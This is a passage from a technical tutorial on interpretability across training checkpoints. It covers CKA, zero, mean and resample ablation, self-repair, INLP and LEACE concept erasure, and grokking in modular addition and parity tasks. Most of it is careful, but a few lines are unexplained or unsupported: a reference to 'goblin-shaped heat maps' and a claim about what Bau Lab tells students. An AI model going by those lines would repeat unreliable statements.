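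They conclude that nearly all layers of the larger models stabilise within the first 20% of training. This seems too strong for scores of 0.7 and 0.8, especially as CKA is insensitive to small features. In the two-feature example, a layer could score 0.99995 without having learned its decisive feature. A better reading is that the *dominant* directions of large models settle early.

The same study links early convergence to the effective rank of a layer's weights, which measures how many dimensions the weights use and how evenly. For attention layers, the correlation between early convergence and high effective rank was 1.00 in the 70M model and 0.73 in the 2.8B model. For MLP layers, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.11. The correlation of 1.00 is based on only six layers, and a layer counted as converging early if it reached a CKA of just 0.45 within the first 10% of training. Diehl Martinez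 and colleagues describe the link as purely correlational.

Researchers can also track layers by a property they care about instead of overall similarity. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) measure the variance of activations within each class of images divided by the variance between classes. Over training, this ratio tends to rise in early layers and fall in late ones. They interpret the rise as better separation between classes, which is doubtful because a higher ratio means more spread within classes relative to the distance between them. Once every layer's direction of change has been stable for 15 epochs (passes through the training data), their program replaces the late layers with a small classifier and continues training. The smaller networks were about as accurate as the full ones. Whether or not their interpretation is right, this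 is direct evidence that the network could do without those layers, which a similarity score cannot provide.

### Using CKA to decide where to look

CKA is most useful at the start of a study, when a researcher has 154 checkpoints and dozens of layers but can run detailed tests on only a few. A drop in CKA between neighbouring checkpoints is a good reason to test that interval more closely, provided the drop is larger than the variation between input samples and remains when extreme activations are removed. If the drop appears only in attention outputs, or only at certain token positions, the researcher can focus probes and head ablations there.

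A flat CKA curve is a poor reason to skip a layer, because a single head might form there without visibly changing the score. For a known mechanism, it is better to compute CKA on the individual head's output at the positions where it should act, or to measure its attention pattern directly.

The layers that change most also may not be the ones that produce a new behaviour. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which CKA showed that fine-tuning BERT mainly alters its top layers, and recommends freezing layers during training to find which ones cause an effect. If the model learns a task equally well with its top layers frozen, it does not need to change those layers to learn the task. Similarly, *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) combines CKA with Procrustes analysis and activation patching to compare a model's activations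 under different instructions. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another and observe the effect on the model's output.

Some researchers manipulate similarity directly. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* trains a damaged model to recover using a teacher model, and adds a penalty for high CKA between them. If the penalty makes recovery worse, alignment with the teacher may be important. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because the goblin-shaped heat maps suggest that a network can lower CKA by moving a few activations that later layers ignore.

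## Ablation at successive checkpoints

Probes and CKA describe a layer's activations, and ablation tests whether the model relies on them. Ablation results are harder to interpret across a series of checkpoints than on a finished model, where they are fairly simple to interpret, because the model's score without ablation changes during training and other parts of the model may learn to compensate for the ablated part.

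### Heads, neurons, directions and subspaces

At each checkpoint, the researcher runs the same prompts through the intact model and through a copy with one part ablated, then compares the scores. The researcher leaves the weights unchanged and ablates an attention head by overwriting its output before it reaches the residual stream, or an MLP neuron by overwriting its activation.

Information often lies along a direction that does not match any single neuron. If w is a vector of length one, the program can remove the part of an activation h that lies along it:

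$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$$

For example, removing w = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). To remove a subspace, the researcher takes k perpendicular unit vectors that span it as the columns of a matrix U and computes h′ = h − UUᵀh.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The program has to replace the missing output with something. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on input x into its average over many inputs, μ, and the deviation from that average, δ(x). This split is useful for comparing the possible replacements.

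| Type | The output μ + δ(x) becomes | What the later layers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | the average and the deviation |
| Mean ablation | μ | the deviation |
| Resample ablation | μ + δ(x′), from another input x′ | the match between the output and this input |

During training, later layers learn to work with a head's usual output. If the head always writes between 4 and 6 along some direction, setting that value to 0 puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing an irrelevant component can therefore disturb later components that do matter, which gives a false impression of what the zeroed component does.

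Mean ablation reduces this problem but does not always solve it. If a head outputs either +1 or −1, its mean can be 0, a value it never outputs. Resampling always uses a value the head does output, but it can supply wrong information instead of none. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that least damages the model's predictions.

The less disruptive methods can also be less informative. In *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablations often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation, which is a sensible precaution.

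The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the shape of the damage curve over training. A head that attends mostly to the first token writes almost the same vector for every input. If later layers come to depend on that constant, zero ablation will do more and more damage, even though the head carries almost no information about the text. Mean ablation leaves the constant in place, so comparing the two curves shows whether the damage comes from removing it. The mean must come from the same checkpoint, because the final model's mean could be as far from an early checkpoint's usual activations as zero is.

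### Damage against a moving baseline

If a model choosing between two answers depends entirely on one attention head throughout training, removing that head at any checkpoint reduces the model to guessing.

| Checkpoint | Intact accuracy | Ablated accuracy | Raw damage | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 |

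The raw damage grows ninefold, but only because the model has more to lose. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, therefore divides the damage by the intact model's lead over chance:

$$D = \frac{\text{clean} - \text{ablated}}{\text{clean} - \text{chance}}$$

This ratio is unreliable when the intact model is close to chance. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.5 is about 1.6 points, a third of the early checkpoint's lead over chance. If the intact model scores below chance, as in the name-completion dip that Dahiya and Blondin found, the denominator is negative and D has no sensible meaning. Plotting the intact and ablated scores directly avoids both problems.

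A large relative loss may also involve very few examples. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, removed five heads from OLMo 1B and tested it on 2,000 synthetic induction sequences. Accuracy fell by three quarters, from 20 correct answers (1%) to five (0.25%). The intact model could hardly do the task, so there was little capability to remove.

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the score used. When Xu removed nine heads from Pythia 1B, the logit of the correct token fell by 3.0 on ordinary text, but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later layers partly rebuilt the missing output. A simpler possibility is that the other logits fell by a similar amount, which would leave the predictions nearly unchanged because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Accuracy dropped from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the ablation did some harm,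 but the correct token's lead over its rivals would be a better measure than its logit alone. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues track a purpose-built ablation score called excluded loss.

### The final parts, or a fresh search

The researcher must also decide which parts to ablate at the earlier checkpoints. They can ablate the parts identified in the final model to learn when those parts began to matter, or search again at every checkpoint to learn when the model first had any mechanism of that kind.

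The two approaches give different dates if one head takes over from another. In this invented example, chance is 0.50:

| Step | Intact accuracy | Without head P | Without head R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 64,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At step 4,000 the model already does the task, using P, so a fresh search at each checkpoint would place the start of the mechanism between steps 1,000 and 4,000. At step 64,000 only R matters, and a researcher who traced R backwards from there would place the start between steps 4,000 and 16,000.

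When Xu searched for induction heads at each of ten checkpoints in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the first set found and the final set shared only about a third of their combined heads. Two of OLMo's three final induction heads had passed the selectivity threshold by 10 billion tokens, but the third passed only at the last checkpoint, after 3 trillion. In Pythia, three early induction heads later lost the pattern, so a study that traced only the final heads would have missed them. Removing these three heads when the circuit first formed lowered accuracy on synthetic induction sequences by 10.2 points, but removing them at the end of training did not lower it.

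Choosing heads by their role in the final model and ablating them at earlier checkpoints can also date a mechanism too early, because a head may have mattered for a different reason at that point. Xu took heads that attend to the first token in the finished OLMo 1B and ablated them after 2 billion tokens of training, before they had this attention pattern. Accuracy fell much more than under random ablations. Xu concludes that the heads' function came before their attention pattern, but the result shows only that the heads mattered, not that they were already doing their later job. In Pythia, the three early induction heads later became first-token heads, so ablating them early in training would partly measure the effect of removing induction.

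A fresh search will always return some head, even in an untrained network. A researcher who ablates all 128 heads of Pythia 1B and keeps the one whose removal does the most damage should therefore confirm the choice on new prompts. Searching by attention pattern takes less compute, but it can select heads that don't help the model and miss heads that do. At step 512 of Pythia 1B, the previous-token heads already had a sharp pattern, yet Xu found that removing them improved the loss. In OLMoE, a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token never passed the induction test, but Xu found that removing it lowered induction performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

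It is best to report both the checkpoint at which a fresh search first finds a working mechanism and the checkpoint at which ablating the final model's components first hurts performance. If the first comes long before the second, the model probably changed how it performs the task.

### Matched random controls

Removing any part of a model can make it perform worse, so the researcher needs to know how much damage an arbitrary removal would do. When the ablation removes heads, a fair control removes the same number of other heads from the same layers. When it removes directions, the control removes random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the original ones. Jiang calls these direction controls *energy-matched*.

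Researchers often express the result as a z-score, which is the damage minus the average control damage, divided by the standard deviation of the control damage. This number is not enough on its own, as Xu's results for OLMo 1B show. Removing a group of heads raised the loss by 1.85 on synthetic sequences and by 1.44 on ordinary text, but the z-scores were 1.8 and 36, because the controls had a standard deviation of 0.69 on synthetic sequences and only 0.04 on ordinary text. Controls may vary as little at early checkpoints, when most heads have little effect, so a rising or falling z-score may reflect the controls and not the mechanism.

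Xu used five control sets of heads per test, so ablating the chosen heads would have a one-in-six chance of doing the most damage even if they were no different from the others. With 500 controls, as in some of Jiang's tests, the chance is about 0.2%.

Some groups of heads are too large to compare with a control group of the same size. By the end of training, Xu counts 202 of OLMo's 256 heads as first-token heads, which leaves only 54 as possible controls. The researcher then has to ablate a smaller sample of the group, and the result may depend on which heads are in it.

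### Single and joint ablation

Removing one head at a time misses mechanisms that several heads share. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), another paper by Xu, tests four heads in the first layer of a transformer after 4,000 training steps.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 |
| All four | 0.151 |
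| Four control heads | 0.847 |

The four separate losses add up to 0.37, but removing all four heads together causes a loss of 0.69. The heads probably duplicate some of each other's work, so the others can partly compensate when one is removed. If two heads instead formed successive steps of a computation, removing either would break it, and removing both would do little further harm.

Redundancy may also change during training. If a second head learns to do the same job as the first, removing either one will do less damage, even though the mechanism has become more robust. The mechanism would then appear to decline across checkpoints if the heads were ablated one at a time, but not if both were ablated together.

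### Self-repair

Some parts of a network change their output when another part is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer made another contribute more to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for single heads of Pythia 1B on a million tokens of text. Later layers compensated for the loss of many heads, though not completely.

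Suppose a head contributes 3 directly to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 1 because later components make up the other 2. If this compensation develops between steps 10,000 and 20,000, the measured damage falls from 3 to 1 over that period, although the head has not changed. Recording the head's direct contribution at each checkpoint as well as the damage would reveal this.

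*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the usual account, in which a backup head switches on when another head is removed. A later head may already be writing −2 in response to the first head's +3. Removing the first head also removes this opposition, so the logit again falls by only 1, even though no backup has taken over. The paper calls such heads *counterweights*. On the "Mary and John" task, all seven heads that followed the paper's rule relating the size of an ablation to its effect were counterweights. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by looking at the later head in the intact model, where a backup would contribute almost nothing and a counterweight would contribute −2.

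### Deleting the direction a probe found

Jiang argues that deleting the direction w that a probe found usually does not remove the variable. This is an objection to using the deletion to test whether the model uses the variable, where many would take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs it and no drop as evidence that it does not.

Jiang trained five kinds of network, including transformers, on three tasks, two of which were saying whether a sequence of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones (parity) and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe fitted after the deletion had an accuracy within 0.02 of the original probe's. For a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 both times. For Mamba, a network that carries a running state instead of using attention, accuracy on parity went from 0.987 to 0.988.

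For example, suppose the network stores a yes-or-no variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second coordinate.

- If later layers read the first coordinate, the model fails at the task although y is still in the layer.
- If later layers read the second coordinate, nothing happens although the model depends entirely on y.

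Neither outcome tells us what the model could do without y, because the ablation never removed y.

### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes more. The researcher fits a linear probe, deletes its directions, fits a new probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. In the example, the second round would delete the second coordinate. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes the combined deletion as

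$$h' = \bigl(I - (R_0 + R_1 + \dots + R_n)\bigr)h$$

where Rᵢ projects onto the directions found in round i.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They deleted each property from the last layer and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly because the input in this test included the word to be predicted.

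| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy afterwards | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the starts of phrases well, but deleting this information did no harm. When BERT had to fill in masked words, however, the deletion lowered its score by 0.8 points, against 0.25 for the control, so the model may use the information slightly in that task. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because only 30 directions were left and the random control did almost as much damage.

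As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, which suggests that INLP had destroyed other information too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, also conclude that INLP makes unnecessary random changes to the activations.

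### What *Refit the Probe* found with INLP

Jiang applied INLP to networks trained on the same tasks and compared it with removing random subspaces of the same size. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which gave the best-known results. Deleting only the probe's direction removed at most 4% of their above-chance accuracy on parity.

| Model and task | New probe after INLP (chance) | Relative loss, INLP | Relative loss, random |
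|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.64 (0.50) | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba-130M, brackets | 0.49 (0.09) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On parity, most of the performance now seems to depend on a representation that had looked irrelevant. Excluding the bracket task, INLP likewise caused drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of network and task in the small four-layer networks, while the random controls caused drops of less than 0.04. The single-direction figures are less certain, because the main text gives 0 to 4.9% for the small networks but an appendix lists 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on parity.

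The reversal is also less surprising than it sounds, because on parity the variable Jiang deletes is the answer the model has to output, and nearly all the tested layers are at or close to the end of the network. After the last layer, only a normalisation step and a linear output layer remain, so if no linear probe can decode the answer there, the output layer will usually fail too. However, one small Mamba network still solved parity after INLP had reduced the probe to chance, perhaps because the normalisation step recovered the answer.

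The bracket task is a stronger test because nesting depth could already be read after the first of the transformer's four layers. Deleting 32 of the 128 directions there removed 0.83 of the accuracy above chance, compared with 0.04 for random directions. Deleting 100 removed 0.93, but the random control also rose to 0.59. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore delete the same number of directions at each checkpoint. Otherwise, the curve may partly reflect how many directions INLP removed.

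The study has other limits. The erasure tests stop at 160 million parameters, and in the pretrained models INLP reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. INLP removes only what a linear probe can detect, so the model could still use the variable in a nonlinear form. Jiang ablated only finished networks, and the paper's training curves show probe accuracy for one seed, so we can't use them to determine when a representation became necessary.

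The refitting check is still worth adopting, because it takes only one extra probe. Jiang also recommends checking that the probe and the ablation use the same activations. These can differ at Pythia's last layer, where standard software returns activations after the final normalisation but an ablation of the layer's output acts before it.

### LEACE

Deleting one direction can be enough. In the example h = (y, y), the average activation is (0, 0) when y = 0 and (1, 1) when y = 1. Deleting the direction between these averages turns both cases into (0, 0), which removes y completely. The probe had learned a different direction.

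*LEACE* (2023) proves a general version of this. No linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. The method (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest edit that achieves this. For a yes-or-no variable, let δ be the difference between the two class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ is invertible, the LEACE formula reduces to

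$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

The fraction estimates how far h lies towards one class, taking account of which directions normally vary together. The formula shifts h back along δ by that amount. LEACE is attractive for a series of checkpoints because it always removes one dimension for a yes-or-no variable, whereas INLP may remove 20 at one checkpoint and 200 at another. The researcher must recompute δ, μ and Σ at each checkpoint.

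*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, since a linear score might still rank examples better than chance, so a refitted probe is a useful check here too. Like INLP, LEACE leaves nonlinear information in place, and later layers could turn it back into a readable form. The LEACE paper deals with this by erasing the variable at every layer in turn.

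### The subspace illusion

An intervention on a direction can also change the model's behaviour when the direction does not carry the variable being studied. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied activation patching along a single direction, which copies only the activation's component along that direction from one input to another. They showed that a direction can seem to carry a variable because it combines two unrelated directions.

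Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but no later layer uses it. The second coordinate can affect the answer, but it is 0 for both inputs. Let v = (1, 1)/√2, a direction that mixes the two coordinates. Replacing B's component along v with A's changes B's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Because the second coordinate is now nonzero, the model may answer as if B were A, although neither coordinate carried the variable to the output in the intact model.

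Ablation can activate the dormant coordinate in the same way. Deleting v from (−1, 0) gives (−½, ½), which could damage the answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction like v for the "Mary and John" task in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They expect similar directions in many MLP layers and think the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

In an MLP layer, the researcher can check for this by splitting v into the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero and the remainder, then repeating the intervention with only the remainder. In the example, the remainder is the dormant coordinate, which is the same for A and B, so patching it would do nothing. Patching a direction that really carries the variable should still have an effect.

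### A checklist for ablation curves

- Fix the prompts, the score and the number of parts or directions to remove before looking at the results.
- Plot intact and ablated scores next to the relative damage, and ignore the latter where the intact model is near chance.
- Test the final model's parts at every checkpoint, search again at each one, and confirm what the search finds on new prompts.
- Compare with many random removals matched for layer and size, and give the actual difference as well as the z-score.
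- Repeat the main result with mean ablation, using means from the same checkpoint.
- Remove suspected duplicates together, and record each part's direct contribution to the answer.
- After deleting a variable, fit a new probe to see whether it has gone.

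## A complete worked case: modular addition and delayed generalisation

An ablation curve is easier to trust when researchers already know how the network works, but they rarely do. The best-known exception is a small transformer that does *modular addition*, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Researchers worked out how the finished network computes its answers, then used that knowledge to measure how far the mechanism had developed earlier in training.

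### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in mathematical tables. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. In one run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got almost all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

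The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a task with permutations of five objects, when networks trained on about 25 to 30% of the table, a 1% decrease in training data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose at about the same time. *Weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other settings.

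### The network and its training

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input is "a b =", where a and b are integers from 0 to 112, and it outputs 113 logits, one for each possible value of a + b modulo 113. The training set contains 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and the test set contains the rest.

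Every step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch, and training lasted 40,000 epochs. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay parameter was 1, so weight decay shrank each weight by 0.1% per step. Without a gradient to maintain it, a weight would halve in about 690 steps, so weights stay large only if they keep lowering the loss.

### From angles to an answer

The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a has angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113, and the embedding stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns and leaves its position unchanged, so a sum of 113 or more has the same position as its remainder modulo 113.

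The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using the standard trigonometric identities. If φ_a and φ_b are the angles for a and b at one frequency, then

$$\cos(\varphi_a+\varphi_b) = \cos\varphi_a\cos\varphi_b - \sin\varphi_a\sin\varphi_b$$
$$\sin(\varphi_a+\varphi_b) = \sin\varphi_a\cos\varphi_b + \cos\varphi_a\sin\varphi_b$$

These identities require the network to multiply values from a and b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the values it moves by attention weights. In two of the four heads, the weights and the values both vary with the sines and cosines of one frequency, so their product contains the required terms. The other two heads mainly amplify the embeddings.

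The output weights compare the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

This equals 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer. The network adds up these cosines for several frequencies, giving the logit

$$z_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where α_k is the strength of each frequency. The main network used five *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

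### 5 + 4 modulo 7

The same method works by hand for a smaller modulus. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With k = 1, each unit is 360/7 = 51.43 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees.

- For 5, the cosine is −0.223 and the sine is −0.975.
- For 4, the cosine is −0.901 and the sine is −0.434.

The identities give a cosine of (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.22 and a sine of (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of about 103 degrees, which is the position of 2. Comparing that angle with each candidate gives the first row of the table, and repeating the calculation with k = 2 gives the second.

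| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With either frequency alone, the right answer scores highest, but only by 0.38. Adding the scores from both frequencies raises the margin to 1.60, because the highest-scoring wrong answers differ between the two. The second frequency matters even more with 113 candidates. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

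### Checking the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account in the weights and activations. For example, in 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. In ablations, removing any key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, but removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the other components were slightly harmful. Deleting the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the five sines and five cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

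### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then turned these ablations into *progress measures*, internal quantities that change steadily before the capability visibly improves. At each checkpoint, they computed the logits for all 12,769 pairs and used a Fourier transform to write them as a sum of waves in a and b. The logits then split into a constant part, the waves at the key frequencies, and everything else:

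$$z = z_0 + z_{\text{key}} + z_{\text{rest}}$$

*Restricted loss* is the loss when only the constant and the key frequencies remain. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies:

$$L_{\text{restricted}} = L(z_0 + z_{\text{key}}), \qquad L_{\text{excluded}} = L_{\text{train}}(z_0 + z_{\text{rest}})$$

Restricted loss is low only if the key frequencies can produce the right answers on their own. Excluded loss tests whether the network relies on those frequencies to answer its training pairs. A network that has memorised the pairs should barely need the key frequencies, because memorised answers have no regular pattern and spread over all frequencies. If removing the few key frequencies ruins its answers on those same pairs, the network has stopped relying on memory alone.

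### Three phases

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the ordinary loss curves barely change for 8,000 epochs. Excluded loss rises throughout, so the network depends increasingly on the key frequencies for answers it had already memorised. The sum of its squared weights falls, which fits the idea that weight decay favours a solution with smaller weights.

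Test accuracy stays low in this phase because the memorising parts interfere with the circuit. Suppose that, on a new pair, the circuit raises the right answer's logit by 4 but leftover memorisation raises a wrong answer's by 6. The network gets the pair wrong even though the circuit is working. If the circuit later contributes 5 and memorisation only 4, the network gets it right. On training pairs, both favour the same answer, so training accuracy doesn't show the shift from memorisation to the circuit. Keeping only the key frequencies removes the interference, and Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy then improved earlier than in the intact network.

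"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" concludes that the circuit forms well before grokking and that the sudden improvement in test performance comes from removing the memorised solution. The first claim is well supported, but circuit formation and cleanup are less separate than their names suggest. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, and its curve bends as grokking begins, so the circuit is still improving when test loss drops.

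Four more runs with other seeds showed the same phases. All finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they formed their circuits and grokked at different times. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run.

### How much depends on data and weight decay

The same network generalised immediately when trained on at least 60% of the pairs, but did not generalise within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10 or 20%. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising requires more weight as the training set grows, while the general algorithm requires the same amount, so above some training set size the algorithm requires less weight than memorising.

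Without weight decay, their network did not grok, and excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests no circuit was forming. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. But Power and colleagues' million-step run used neither, so some networks can grok without explicit regularisation if they train long enough. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also derives grokking without weight decay in a simple statistical model, where the delay depends on the initial weights, the strength of the signal and the number of examples per dimension.

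*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) turned the efficiency argument into predictions. If a generalising network continues training on too few examples, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again and test accuracy should fall. This "ungrokking" happened on many tasks, often taking test accuracy to nearly zero. Near the critical amount of data, the two solutions are about equally efficient and a network may generalise only partly. These tests are stronger evidence for competition between the two solutions than the original curves, because the theory predicted new behaviour. The critical amount is only approximate. Networks reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples when trained from scratch, but with only 800 to 1,000 when ungrokking.

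### An explanation in hindsight

Calculating restricted loss at epoch 3,000 requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified only in the finished network. Even with the right frequencies, they had no threshold for predicting when test accuracy was about to jump. They acknowledge this and leave prediction to future work. Bau Lab nevertheless tells students that tracking the circuits could predict grokking 2,000 epochs early, a figure the study does not support.

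The need to know the frequencies is the easier problem to solve. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues describe computing excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and taking the highest, which gives similar curves. This still assumes that the network will eventually use a few frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves, for an idealised network, that the initial weights determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron. If all frequencies start equally strong, the one whose phases are closest to alignment dominates. A researcher might therefore be able to identify some of the frequencies before training, at least in networks that resemble the idealised one.

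*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) raises another objection, that the three phases describe training only at a high level and do not explain why gradient descent follows that path.

### Hidden progress on parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a case with a clearer theory. Its networks receive n bits, each written as +1 or −1, and must output the product of k of them. Nothing indicates which k bits matter, as in the three-of-sixteen task used by Baherwani and colleagues. The task is difficult because finding only some of the k bits doesn't help predict the answer. If three bits matter, the product of two of them has zero correlation with the answer.

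The networks saw new examples at every step, so they could not memorise a training set. Their accuracy still stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some should have if training were a random search for the solution. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network received.

Barak and colleagues instead found a small bias in the gradient from the first step. Consider one neuron with five inputs, two of which matter, and equal starting weights. With the simple loss they use for this illustration, the average gradient step raises the two relevant weights and lowers the three irrelevant ones, by amounts proportional to 3/16 and 1/16 respectively. A single neuron cannot compute the product of the two relevant inputs, so this change doesn't show up in its errors, but its weights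 already distinguish the relevant inputs from the others. In larger networks this difference accumulates until the output improves.

Their progress measure is the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

$$\rho(t) = \max_i \lvert w_i(t) - w_i(0) \rvert$$

ρ grows during the plateau and behaves differently when the labels are random. Unlike restricted loss, it can be computed without knowing the finished solution. But the theory covers only one task, and a weight can move a long way for other reasons, so ρ would be hard to interpret in a language model.

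When Barak and colleagues limited the number of examples, the networks memorised them first and grokked later. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied such a network with 1,000 neurons, trained on 1,000 examples. Each example had 40 bits, of which three mattered. At each point in training, they removed the neurons with the smallest input weights and counted how many had to remain to reproduce the network's predictions. This number fell by orders of magnitude around the jump in test accuracy, and by the end six to eight neurons were enough. The weights of those neurons began to grow rapidly shortly before the jump, while most others shrank.

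They also question whether the early network only memorises. In a separate experiment on modular addition, the network's accuracy on new pairs before grokking matched the share of those pairs it could solve by swapping the two numbers and recalling the answer. It had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a, a modest form of generalisation.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also add in other ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found that a standard transformer used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. When they held the attention weights constant, the network could no longer use attention to multiply, and it learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

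The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but then averages the points for a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint gives the answer. If a and b are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The logit therefore has an extra factor:

$$z_c \propto \lvert\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\rvert \, \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

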